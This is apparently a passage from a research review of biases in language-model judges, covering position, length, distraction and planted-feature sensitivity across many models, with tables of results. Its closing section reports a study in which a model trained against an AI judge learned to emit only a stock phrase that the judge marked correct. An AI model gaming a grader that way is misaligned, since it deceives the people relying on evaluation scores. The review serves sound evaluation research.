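Stronger judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues compared five small open models with three strong models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on the same 400 pairs. Average accuracy was 66% for the open models and 92% for the strong ones, but the strong models' errors were also more correlated (0.56, compared with 0.20 for the open models). Mislabelled pairs could explain part of this, since good judges would all be marked wrong on the same ones. Adding the five open models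 to a panel of six strong ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority verdict from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong judges on their own reached 93.3%.

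## Position and length bias in 21 judges of 2024 to 2026

Norman and colleagues tested a much wider range of judges than Yang and colleagues. Their 21 models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and seven other developers, and were all released between April 2024 and March 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with one labelled as better.

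They measured net position bias on MT-Bench for all 21 judges, and flip rates on MT-Bench and JudgeBench for 17 of them. The last column of the table gives a measure of capability, each judge's agreement with the RewardBench labels. The unit is Cohen's κ, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the label, and p_e is the share on which it would match by luck alone. A judge that guesses gets a κ of about 0, and a perfect judge gets 1.

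| Judge | Released | Net position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | κ, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Apr 2025 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.616 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Apr 2025 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.817 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 0.053 | 7.8% | 18.1% | 0.809 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.045 | – | – | 0.745 |
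| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.873 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.898 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Mar 2026 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.834 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.798 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.879 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 0.002 | – | – | 0.830 |

### A loose trend

Qwen 3 8B was the weakest judge on RewardBench and had the most net position bias, but among the other judges, RewardBench performance was only loosely related to bias. Net position bias rose with each OpenAI flagship release, from 0.045 for GPT-4o to 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro had more net bias than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.4-mini had much less than the stronger GPT-5.4.

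Before testing the frontier models, Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason would all have a net bias below 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) did not. But they had switched reasoning off for those two and left Gemini 3.1 Pro a reasoning budget of 128 tokens, so reasoning before the verdict may be one cause of low position bias.

Flip rates follow capability more closely than net bias does. GPT-5.4-mini flipped more often than GPT-5.4 on both benchmarks, and its net bias was low only because its flips went in both directions about equally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had slightly more net bias (0.015) than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.008) but flipped only a little over half as often.

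Rank correlations show the same difference. A value of −1 would mean that the more capable of any two judges always had less bias. For the 17 judges with flip rates, the correlation between κ on RewardBench and net position bias is −0.52. It is −0.64 for the flip rate on MT-Bench and −0.86 for the flip rate on JudgeBench. These correlations are less circular than the one from Yang and colleagues because capability and position bias are measured on different pairs, though a judge's flips on RewardBench also lower its κ there. This is good evidence that more capable judges flip less on difficult pairs, and weaker evidence that they have less net bias.

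The net bias figures also have a problem of their own. Without ties, net bias can't exceed half the flip rate, but nine of the 17 judges break this limit. Qwen 3 8B has a net bias of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189, which should allow at most 0.095. Ties are the likeliest explanation, since judges could declare them on MT-Bench. If ties stay in the count, the formula for net bias gives

|L − T| / 2

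where L is the first slot's lead over the second, as a share of all verdicts, and T is the share of ties. Ties can therefore hide a bias as well as inflate it. A judge with a 10-point lead for the first slot and 10% ties would seem to have no bias at all. Small differences in net bias, such as that between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, may therefore mean little.

Most judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, with the average flip rate rising from 9.9% to 17.3% and GPT-4o-mini's from 12.7% to 38.0%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less often there, probably because they could usually work out which answer was correct, while many MT-Bench pairs come down to taste. A pair that is nearly a tie for a weak judge can therefore be easy for a strong one to decide.

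### Why reliable judges can still be biased

Norman and colleagues also ran each prompt three to five times and measured how well the verdicts agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts in every run. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of the 17 judges, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came second with 0.988. These two judges also had the most net position bias.

A judge can be both reliable and biased by position, because the order of the answers is part of the prompt and has the same effect each time the prompt is repeated. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable and have the largest possible net bias, 0.5.

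MiniMax M2.7 shows the opposite combination, with the lowest reliability of the 17 judges on MT-Bench (0.888) but a net bias of only 0.020. Its verdicts differed from the majority of its own three runs 5.7% of the time, so two identical calls disagreed on about 11% of answer pairs. Random variation could therefore explain more than half of its 18.1% flip rate. For Qwen 3 8B, the same calculation gives about 1%, so almost all of its flips came from the order of the answers. This fits the error correlations that Yang and colleagues found in the two families.

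### Length correlations close to zero

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. On MT-Bench, this correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They concluded that tests of judges no longer need to emphasize length bias when judges compare answers under a standard prompt, but cautioned that they had tried only one prompt and one measure.

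A correlation this close to zero would be surprising even in an unbiased judge, because longer answers are often better. To produce it, a preference for short answers would have to cancel this advantage almost exactly in all 21 judges.

The 21 correlations are also closer to zero than chance would usually make them. With 2,391 comparisons, a correlation whose true value is zero typically comes out about 0.02 above or below zero. The largest of the 21 is half that size, and most are less than a quarter of it. The judges saw the same pairs, so their correlations aren't independent, but such different models should still have varied more.

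An error in combining the two orders could produce this result. Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in both orders. If the analysis records the winner by slot but doesn't reverse the length difference when the answers swap places, it counts one verdict for the longer answer and the other for the shorter. The two verdicts on every stable pair then cancel out, however strong the length bias. Norman and colleagues do not describe this step, so they may not have made the error, but the possibility makes their figures weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

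A direct test of five of the same judges gave very different results. Sadman Kabir Soumik ran it in spring 2025 and published it in 2026 in another paper called *Judging the Judges*. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers in which the longer version, averaging 178 words, elaborated on the shorter one, averaging 64, without adding facts. A judge with no length bias should therefore have called a tie or slightly preferred the shorter answer. Each judge's score is the share of pairs on which it chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter.

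| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Length score, plain prompt (Soumik) | Length score, step-by-step prompt (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

With the plain prompt, three of the five judges clearly favoured longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones, but the evidence for this reversed bias is weak. Its score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means that it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, and the lean disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis. GPT-4o changed much more with the step-by-step prompt, going from neutral to a clear preference for longer answers, so length bias depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

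Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. With the plain prompt, each of the five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they weren't simply rewarding or punishing length. Length bias also didn't follow capability. The two judges that did not favour length under the plain prompt were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which had the lowest and highest κ of the five on RewardBench in the tests by Norman and colleagues.

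Soumik's study also shows how easily an analysis can get the direction of a length bias wrong. The original analysis confused an answer's position with its length. Soumik later corrected the scores, but one sentence in the paper still describes a preference for shorter answers across all the models.

Zarei and colleagues found a strong link between length and verdict when four judges compared first drafts of ordinary summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs that had a winner, and the correlation was about 0.25. Two of these judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B, had correlations of only 0.010 and 0.002 in the study by Norman and colleagues. A longer summary can cover more of the article, so the 0.25 correlation is not all bias. Zarei and colleagues then had the summarising models revise their drafts until each was close to 10% of its article's length. The longer summary still won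 57% of the time, though winners were only about one word longer on average. Most of the link therefore came from larger differences in length, whether through bias or extra content.

### Capable judges that flip often

Controlling for length, Zarei and colleagues measured flips on 1,200 pairs per judge. They placed the article either above or below the two summaries and required the judge to pick a winner.

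| Judge | Article above: flips to first / second slot | Article below: flips to first / second slot |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% / 1% | 7% / 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% / 12% | 8% / 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% / 17% | 10% / 36% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 19% / 6% | 11% / 12% |

Total flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-oss 120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, though the difference was only one percentage point for GPT-oss 120B with the article below. The direction of the bias therefore depended more on the layout of the prompt than on the choice of judge.

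In the tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-oss 120B flipped on only 5% of MT-Bench pairs and 12% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with about 24% on the summaries here. So a judge's flip rate on general questions can be a poor predictor of its flip rate on summaries.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a more extreme case. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave three judges 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection of news summaries by 16 systems. Haiku chose the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second slot both times on 273 pairs and the first on 27, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second on 68 and the first on 38. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the same Haiku model had a net bias of 0.041 and flipped on 12% of MT-Bench pairs.

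Haiku is also much more capable than GPT-4o-mini, with a κ of 0.873 on RewardBench compared with 0.622, so the more capable judge was far more biased here. A preference for the summary nearest the article can't explain this result, because the article appeared above the summaries and Haiku avoided the slot next to it. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, only GPT-4o-mini favoured the slot further from the article, as Haiku did here, and it did so in the same layout. The prompt allowed only a one-letter reply, so the judge couldn't write out its reasoning, which may have increased the bias.

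### Near ties and forced choice

Judges flip more often when two answers are close in quality, and the model behind *BayesJudge* offers a simple explanation. It treats position as a fixed push that adds to the difference in quality. Let θ be the advantage of one answer over the other, and β the push towards the first slot. The log-odds that the judge prefers that answer are

2θ + 2β when it comes first, and
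2θ − 2β when it comes second.

The judge favours the same answer in both orders when the quality difference θ is larger in size than the position effect β, but its likelier verdict changes with the order when β is larger. Ignoring ties and random variation, the flip rate under this model is the share of pairs for which θ is smaller in size than β.

A stronger judge might therefore flip less because position affects it less or because it detects a larger difference between the same two answers. Flip rates alone can't separate these explanations, but the low rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench fit the second. If that explanation is right, position bias could return whenever a strong judge compares answers that it can't tell apart.

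Zhang and colleagues estimated position bias, β, at −2.35 for Haiku, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and close to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When two summaries are equally good, the odds of choosing the one in the second slot are about 110 to 1 for Haiku and 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini. But these estimates assume the same quality difference, θ, for every judge of a given pair, so a judge that detects little difference between summaries would also get a β far from zero.

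Zarei and colleagues likewise suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. In their test, pairs on which a judge flipped were barely more similar in wording than the others (average similarity 0.876 versus 0.868). But this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases and two summaries can use similar words while differing in quality.

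Forced choice turns near ties into flips. A judge that can't separate two summaries must still name one. If it always picks the same slot, every such pair flips, and if it picks at random, about half do. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced verdicts also hide how many pairs were near ties. For example, a judge would pick answer A 60% of the time if it preferred A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. It would also pick A 60% of the time if it preferred A in 30% of cases and B in 20%, saw no difference in the other 50%, and split those 60:40.

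Letting the judge declare a tie worked poorly as the only remedy for position bias. When Zarei and colleagues added the option, clear reversals became rarer in seven of the eight settings, but total disagreement between the two orders rose in six. Many judges now named a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other. With the article above the summaries, GPT-5-mini's clear reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but in another 26% it now declared a tie in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie in this layout, yet its total disagreement still rose from 53% to 70%.

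Asking the judge to analyse each summary on four separate criteria before comparing them, and allowing ties, worked better. This cut disagreement by 44% to 65% in every setting, compared with judging by criterion without the prior analysis or ties. Much of the improvement came from ties. Judges declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Ties are reasonable if the summaries are equally good, but there were no human verdicts to check whether they were.

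Letting judges declare a tie can also make position bias look smaller than it is. Soumik reported a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges, but the two answers in each test pair were identical, so a judge only had to notice this and declare a tie. Soumik also tested 400 ordinary MT-Bench pairs, in which the answers differed, and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. This raised the share of ties from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so order still changed a substantial share of verdicts.

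### Position effects in question answering

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested position effects in models ranging from a 1.7B model to frontier models, using question answering rather than judging. The study placed the correct option first in all of MMLU's four-option questions, then second in all of them, and so on, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. It used four prompts, which asked for a direct answer or for reasoning first, with or without five worked examples.

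| Gap in accuracy, percentage points | Direct answer, no examples | Reasoning first, no examples | Average of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale greatly reduces position bias, but their results support this mainly for the smallest models. The average gap fell by about 15 points from 1.7B to 8B parameters, then showed no steady decline up to the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. Flip rates in *Will the Judge Flip?* followed a similar pattern.

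The average for the 1.7B model also depends heavily on one prompt. When the prompt gave five worked examples and asked for a direct answer, the model's gap was 56.9 points. It was about 5 points with either prompt that asked for reasoning. Asking for reasoning narrowed the gap for most models, but not for GPT-5.2.

These results apply only partly to judging. An MMLU question has one right option, and a model that knows the answer has little need to rely on position. A judge may have to compare two answers with no real difference between them, where more knowledge wouldn't help. Even in question answering, a model with a small gap under some conditions could have a large one under others. With the prompt that asked for reasoning but gave no examples, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese.

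## Distractions and surface features planted in the answers

Irrelevant details other than order and length can also change a verdict. To test for them, researchers take pairs of answers that a judge ranks correctly, add something irrelevant to the prompt or to the worse answer, and count how often the verdict changes. The addition can be a distraction, such as a remark in the prompt about what one assistant likes to eat, or a surface feature of the answer, such as a citation or a confident tone.

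Suppose a judge correctly prefers the answer "0.9 is greater than 0.11" to "0.11 is greater than 0.9". In an illustration from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, the worse answer then gains a citation of an invented book on "numeric hierarchy". If the judge now prefers that answer, the citation probably changed the verdict. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 such pairs right without the citations, but gets 12 of those 80 wrong when the citations are added. Its sensitivity to invented citations is then 12/80, or 15%.

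Some of those 12 verdicts might have changed even without the citation. A judge that tossed a coin would have a sensitivity of 50%, because half of its right verdicts would turn wrong on the next run. Running the unedited prompt twice shows how many verdicts change by chance. It also helps to count the verdicts that change from wrong to right. If 5 of the 20 wrong verdicts become right when the citation appears, accuracy has fallen by only 7 points.

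### Irrelevant remarks and majority opinion

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of judges of many sizes. Each of its 16 judges compared answers to 50 questions, in both orders. One test added a sentence to the prompt saying that 85% of people believed one system was better. Another added a sentence saying that one system liked to eat oranges and apples. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the system named in the added sentence. The table leaves out four judges that often failed to give a valid verdict.

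| Judge | Listed size | Chose the system with the claimed majority | Chose the system in the irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 175B | 86% | 6% |
| InstructGPT | 175B | 85% | 54% |
| Cohere | 54B | 82% | 14% |
| Falcon | 40B | 28% | 40% |
| Alpaca | 13B | 75% | 81% |
| Vicuna | 13B | 81% | 78% |
| OpenAssistant | 12B | 72% | 82% |
| Mistral | 7B | 54% | 2% |
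| Baize | 7B | 82% | 24% |
| WizardLM | 7B | 76% | 27% |
| MPT | 7B | 95% | 52% |

Larger judges were not consistently less distracted. The three judges with 12 or 13 billion parameters followed the irrelevant remark most often, and all four 7B judges followed it less. ChatGPT and InstructGPT have the same listed size but very different scores, so training probably mattered more than size. A judge that resists one cue may still follow another. ChatGPT rarely followed the remark about food but nearly always followed the claimed majority. A majority opinion is less clearly irrelevant, though, because a real one would be some evidence of quality.

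The lowest scores are hard to interpret. Koo and colleagues took 25% as the neutral score, because a judge choosing at random would pick the named system in both orders that often. A judge that ignored the remark and always gave consistent verdicts would pick it about half the time, on merit. GPT-4's score of zero therefore can't just mean that it ignored the remark. Either it avoided the named system, or the count left out cases in which it would have chosen that system anyway. The high scores are clearer evidence of bias. Vicuna chose the system with the claimed majority 81% of the time and the system in the irrelevant remark 78% of the time, compared with 47% and 35% for crowd workers who took the same tests.

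Training a small model to judge can make it less biased than a larger one. *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)* (2024) found that its own 8B and 12B judges were less biased than some larger models, including Llama-3-70B, on Koo and colleagues' benchmark.

### What changed between ChatGPT and its successors

Ye and colleagues tested six more capable judges in 2024. They also ran the unedited prompt a second time, a safeguard the earlier study lacked. Their robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, whereas the table shows the share that changed.

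| Verdicts that changed | ChatGPT | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | GLM-4 | Qwen2-72B | Claude-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pairs from preference data* | | | | | | |
| Second run, no edit | 9% | 14% | 8% | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| Irrelevant remark | 29% | 27% | 21% | 19% | 22% | 12% |
| Claimed majority | 31% | 36% | 21% | 31% | 29% | 39% |
| Invented citation | 34% | 15% | 21% | 20% | 22% | 14% |
| *Pairs from maths and science* | | | | | | |
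| Second run, no edit | 0% | 1% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Emotional tone | 20% | 35% | 30% | 32% | 35% | 34% |

ChatGPT, the oldest and weakest of the six judges, changed the most verdicts in response to irrelevant remarks and invented citations. Claude-3.5 changed only slightly more verdicts after an irrelevant remark than when it saw the same prompt twice. About half of GPT-4-Turbo's changes after such a remark could also have been random. So distraction fell with capability here, and a weaker judge may differ from a stronger one partly in how random its verdicts are.

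The claimed majority had the opposite effect on Claude-3.5, which changed more verdicts than any other judge. This was probably not because it failed to notice the manipulation. When Ye and colleagues asked models to look for bias in judging prompts, Claude-3.5 identified 92% of the planted majority claims and GPT-4-Turbo identified all of them, so a judge can evidently recognise a cue when asked about it and still follow it.

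Emotional tone is the best evidence so far for the trade hypothesis. All five stronger judges changed 30–35% of their verdicts when an answer became emotional, compared with 20% for ChatGPT, and hardly any of these changes were random. Ye and colleagues found that judges tended to prefer neutral answers, so the emotion mostly didn't persuade the stronger judges. Accuracy therefore fell when the better answer became emotional and rose when the worse one did. A maths answer that laments the cruelty of reality is arguably a worse answer, so marking it down may be good judgement rather than bias.

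Irrelevant content also seems to count against an answer more than in its favor. Adding it to the better answer disrupted verdicts more than adding it to the worse one, the opposite of what we would expect if it made answers more appealing. A test that plants features only in the worse answer misses this kind of bias.

### Twelve planted features

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduced JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 4,504 pairs with human preference labels. The benchmark covers twelve biases, and the researchers planted each one in one of four ways:

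- For seven surface features, a language model rewrote the worse answer to be longer, cite an authority, have attractive formatting, sound confident, agree with the user, use emotional language, or include specific details such as numbers and technical terms.
- For gender and race, a prefix on the better answer identified its writer as a member of a group.
- For the two context cues, the prompt either claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, or put the better answer first and inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" before the second, as if the second were a correction.
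- For position, the worse answer moved from the second slot to the first.

Rewriting can accidentally improve the worse answer, so the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the rewritten and prefixed pairs again, and dropped those where it no longer agreed with the human label. Two PhD students then checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that 95 had the intended feature and 97 kept the original order of quality.

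The benchmark's bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is the measure from the example of the invented book:

BSR = (pairs right before planting and wrong after) / (pairs right before planting)

Starting from right verdicts is meant to separate bias from lack of knowledge, since a judge that already prefers the worse answer can't be misled into preferring it. The table gives the BSR, in per cent, for five of the 18 judges.

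| Planted feature | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 66.0 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Authority | 28.2 | 12.9 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| Formatting | 41.1 | 22.4 | 13.7 | 17.6 | 22.1 |
| Confident tone | 35.3 | 17.7 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| Agreement with the user | 39.7 | 26.9 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Emotional tone | 22.3 | 10.6 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
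| Specific details | 45.5 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Gender | 16.3 | 21.7 | 18.9 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Race | 21.7 | 29.5 | 25.5 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Claimed majority | 43.6 | 21.7 | 8.8 | 15.1 | 19.5 |
| "Wait" between answers | 13.5 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Position | 52.8 | 45.8 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| **Overall** | 35.2 | 22.2 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| Accuracy before planting | 69.1 | 75.8 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

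The more accurate judges were much less sensitive overall, and the BSR probably understates the improvement. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on only 118, so planting the features cut its accuracy by about 22 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, a loss of about two points, so most of its changes cancelled out. Some of those changes were probably random, and in others Claude may have penalized an answer for the planted feature.

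Specialised training did not reliably help. The specialised judges Prometheus-7B and Auto-J-13B had overall rates of 42.4% and 38.5%, compared with 26.9% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. This contrasts with the result of *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, so training data and method seem to matter a lot. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which outputs only a score, averaged 11.9% on the nine features that apply to such judges. Qwen3-8B, the model it is named after, averaged 21.7% on the same nine when it wrote out its verdicts.

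### Sensitivity by size

To isolate the effect of size, the same study tested Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In judges that wrote out a verdict, the BSR fell noticeably as size increased. In judges that output only a score, it was low at every size and changed little, which the researchers attribute to training on differences between scores. At 7 billion parameters, the BSR was 10.8% for judges that wrote verdicts and 12.2% for those that output only scores.

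However, all of these judges had first been trained to resist the planted features. The curves therefore show how well models of different sizes learned to resist those features, not how sensitivity varies with size in judges without this training. For the 7B judge that wrote out verdicts, the training cut the BSR from 26.9% to 10.8%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 10.2%.

The low rates after training also don't mean that the judges ignored the features:

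| Accuracy of 7B judges | Before planting | After planting |
|---|---|---|
| Written verdict, no extra training | 71.7% | 61.4% |
| Written verdict, trained against the features | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Score only, ordinary training | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Score only, trained against the features | 75.5% | 80.5% |

A judge that ignored the features would be equally accurate before and after they were planted. The judges trained against them were more accurate afterward, and almost half of the wrong verdicts from the judge that wrote them out became right. This is probably because the extra training examples nearly always put the features in the worse answer, so the judges learned to treat a citation or attractive formatting as a bad sign. Such a judge would be unfair to a good answer with a real citation. The BSR doesn't capture this aversion because it counts only changes from right to wrong. The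 flat line for judges that output only a score may therefore reflect a learned aversion that is equally strong at every size.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) added distracting material to the prompts of six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B, that did not have this special training. The models were solving tasks, not judging answers. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, but the only large improvement was from 4B to 8B, and the 14B and 32B models performed almost identically. Flip rates in the Qwen3 judges also fell most among the smaller models, though the sharpest drop was from 1.7B to 4B.

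Letting a model reason before it judges can help it resist distractions without any change in size. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B judge 1,000 pairs of answers, and added either a remark about one assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter or a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer. Reasoning raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same from 89.2% to 93.8% after the remark, and from 86.6% to 91.8% after the majority claim.

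### Ignoring the feature or seeing the quality gap

A falling sensitivity rate has the same two possible explanations as a falling flip rate. The stronger judge may ignore the planted feature, or it may just see the difference in quality between the answers more clearly.

Let θ again be the advantage that the judge sees in the better answer, and γ the pull of the planted feature towards the worse one. Leaving out random variation, the verdict changes from right to wrong when

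0 < θ < γ

Suppose γ is 1 for both a small and a large judge. If the small judge's estimates of the better answer's advantage are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the feature will change 25% of its correct verdicts. If the large judge's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the feature will change only 10%. The large judge therefore has a lower BSR, although the feature influences both judges equally. The large judge would still follow the feature when two answers were about equally good, which is common when two strong models compete.

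Three kinds of data could distinguish between the explanations. The most direct would come from testing judges on pairs of equal quality, where θ is zero and only the feature's pull affects the choice. If larger judges chose the answer with the feature as often as small ones did, they would not have learned to ignore it.

A second option is to record how far the judge's preference moves, even when the verdict stays the same. This is the change in the gap between the two scores for judges that output scores, and the change in the probability of naming each answer for open models that write a verdict. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, the planted features shrank the average gap between the better and the worse answer in all seven off-the-shelf judges that output scores. But all seven had about 8 billion parameters, so this result doesn't show whether the effect weakens with size. A comparison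 across sizes would also need a common unit, because different judges use different score ranges. One could divide the effect of a planted citation by the effect of a planted factual error.

Finally, researchers could plant the same feature in easy and hard pairs. Ye and colleagues suggest that bias was weaker on their maths and science pairs because the quality gap was clearer there. Their data can't show whether this is right, because they tested different features on the two sets, and emotional tone had a large effect on the maths and science pairs. Jayarao and colleagues provide better evidence because they planted the same sentences in both easy and hard pairs. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B kept 94.7% of its verdicts on ordinary chat pairs after the remark about volunteering was added, but only 84.1% on hard chat pairs. With the majority claim, the figures were 92.2% and 79.2%. Random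 changes could explain part of the difference, since judges also contradict themselves more on close pairs.

The same pattern holds for reasoning, which raised the model's accuracy on hard chat pairs from 60.1% to 78.8%. So at least some of the model's added resistance to distraction probably came from picking the better answer more often.

Larger judges may resist planted features in comparisons mainly because they see which answer is better. If so, size should help less when judges score one answer at a time, with no better answer to compare it with. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added seven kinds of persuasive language to answers from six benchmarks and measured whether 14 judges raised their scores. Llama 3.2 1B was very vulnerable, but among larger models, size did not reliably help. Persuasion worked in more of the 42 combinations of benchmark and technique on Llama 3.1 70B than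 on the 8B version, and in more on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini. These results fit the explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the persuasive language differed from the features in JudgeBiasBench, and the number of successful combinations doesn't show how strong each effect was.

### Features that resist scale

In JudgeBiasBench, sensitivity to authority, specific details and length fell steeply from the weakest judges to the strongest. Sensitivity to formatting was more persistent, with a BSR of 22.4% for Qwen3-8B, 22.2% for the Skywork judge of the same size and 22.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Skywork judge and Claude were both clearly less sensitive than Qwen3-8B to every other surface feature. Some of the changes in verdict after formatting was added may have been correct, because the human check found that the better-formatted answer had become the better answer in two of 16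 pairs.

Claims that a majority preferred an answer also still swayed some strong judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a BSR of 19.5%, slightly below Qwen3-8B's 21.7%, while o4-mini's was 8.8%. Together with the high figure for Claude-3.5 in the earlier study, this suggests that sensitivity to majority opinion depends more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable they are.

Of the twelve rates, only the one for the "wait" between the answers was higher for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for Qwen3-8B. Position bias probably explains this. The better answer always came first in this test, so Qwen3-8B's strong preference for the first slot offset a cue that favoured the second. o4-mini was slightly more sensitive than GPT-3.5-Turbo to gender and race, but both differences are small enough to be chance. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence of a trade-off between crude and subtle biases.

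However, the way the researchers built the benchmark may have hidden such a trade. They dropped rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the human label, which also removed any pairs where the planted feature had fooled Gemini. If strong judges tend to make the same mistakes, those pairs are the most likely to fool other strong judges. A fixed list of twelve biases can also miss weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for. *BiasScope* (2026) instead has a language model search for new biases in judges of different families and sizes, and uses the results to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench.

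## Empty answers marked correct by small and large judges

Training a model against an AI judge can expose a weakness in the judge that no researcher thought to test. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions while Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each reply matched a reference answer. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model had stopped answering the questions and was producing only a stock phrase used to introduce a solution. On 5,000 new questions, one such phrase made up 94% of its replies, and the judge marked about 90% of all its replies correct.

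In the Qwen2.5 family, the 72B judge marked replies that contained no answer as correct far more often than the 7B judge did. This error is cruder than a bias towards long or well-formatted answers, so it should be among the first to disappear if crude errors fade as judges grow.

### False positives on replies without content

To measure the problem, Zhao and colleagues gave judges ten replies without content, some only punctuation and others a stock opening phrase. The judge computes

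J(q, a*, o) → {YES, NO}

where q is the question, a* the reference answer and o the reply. The prompt tells it to say NO if the reply is unclear or incomplete. The false positive rate is the share of wrong replies that get a YES. Measuring it usually requires someone to label the replies, but here every reply is wrong, so every YES is a false positive.

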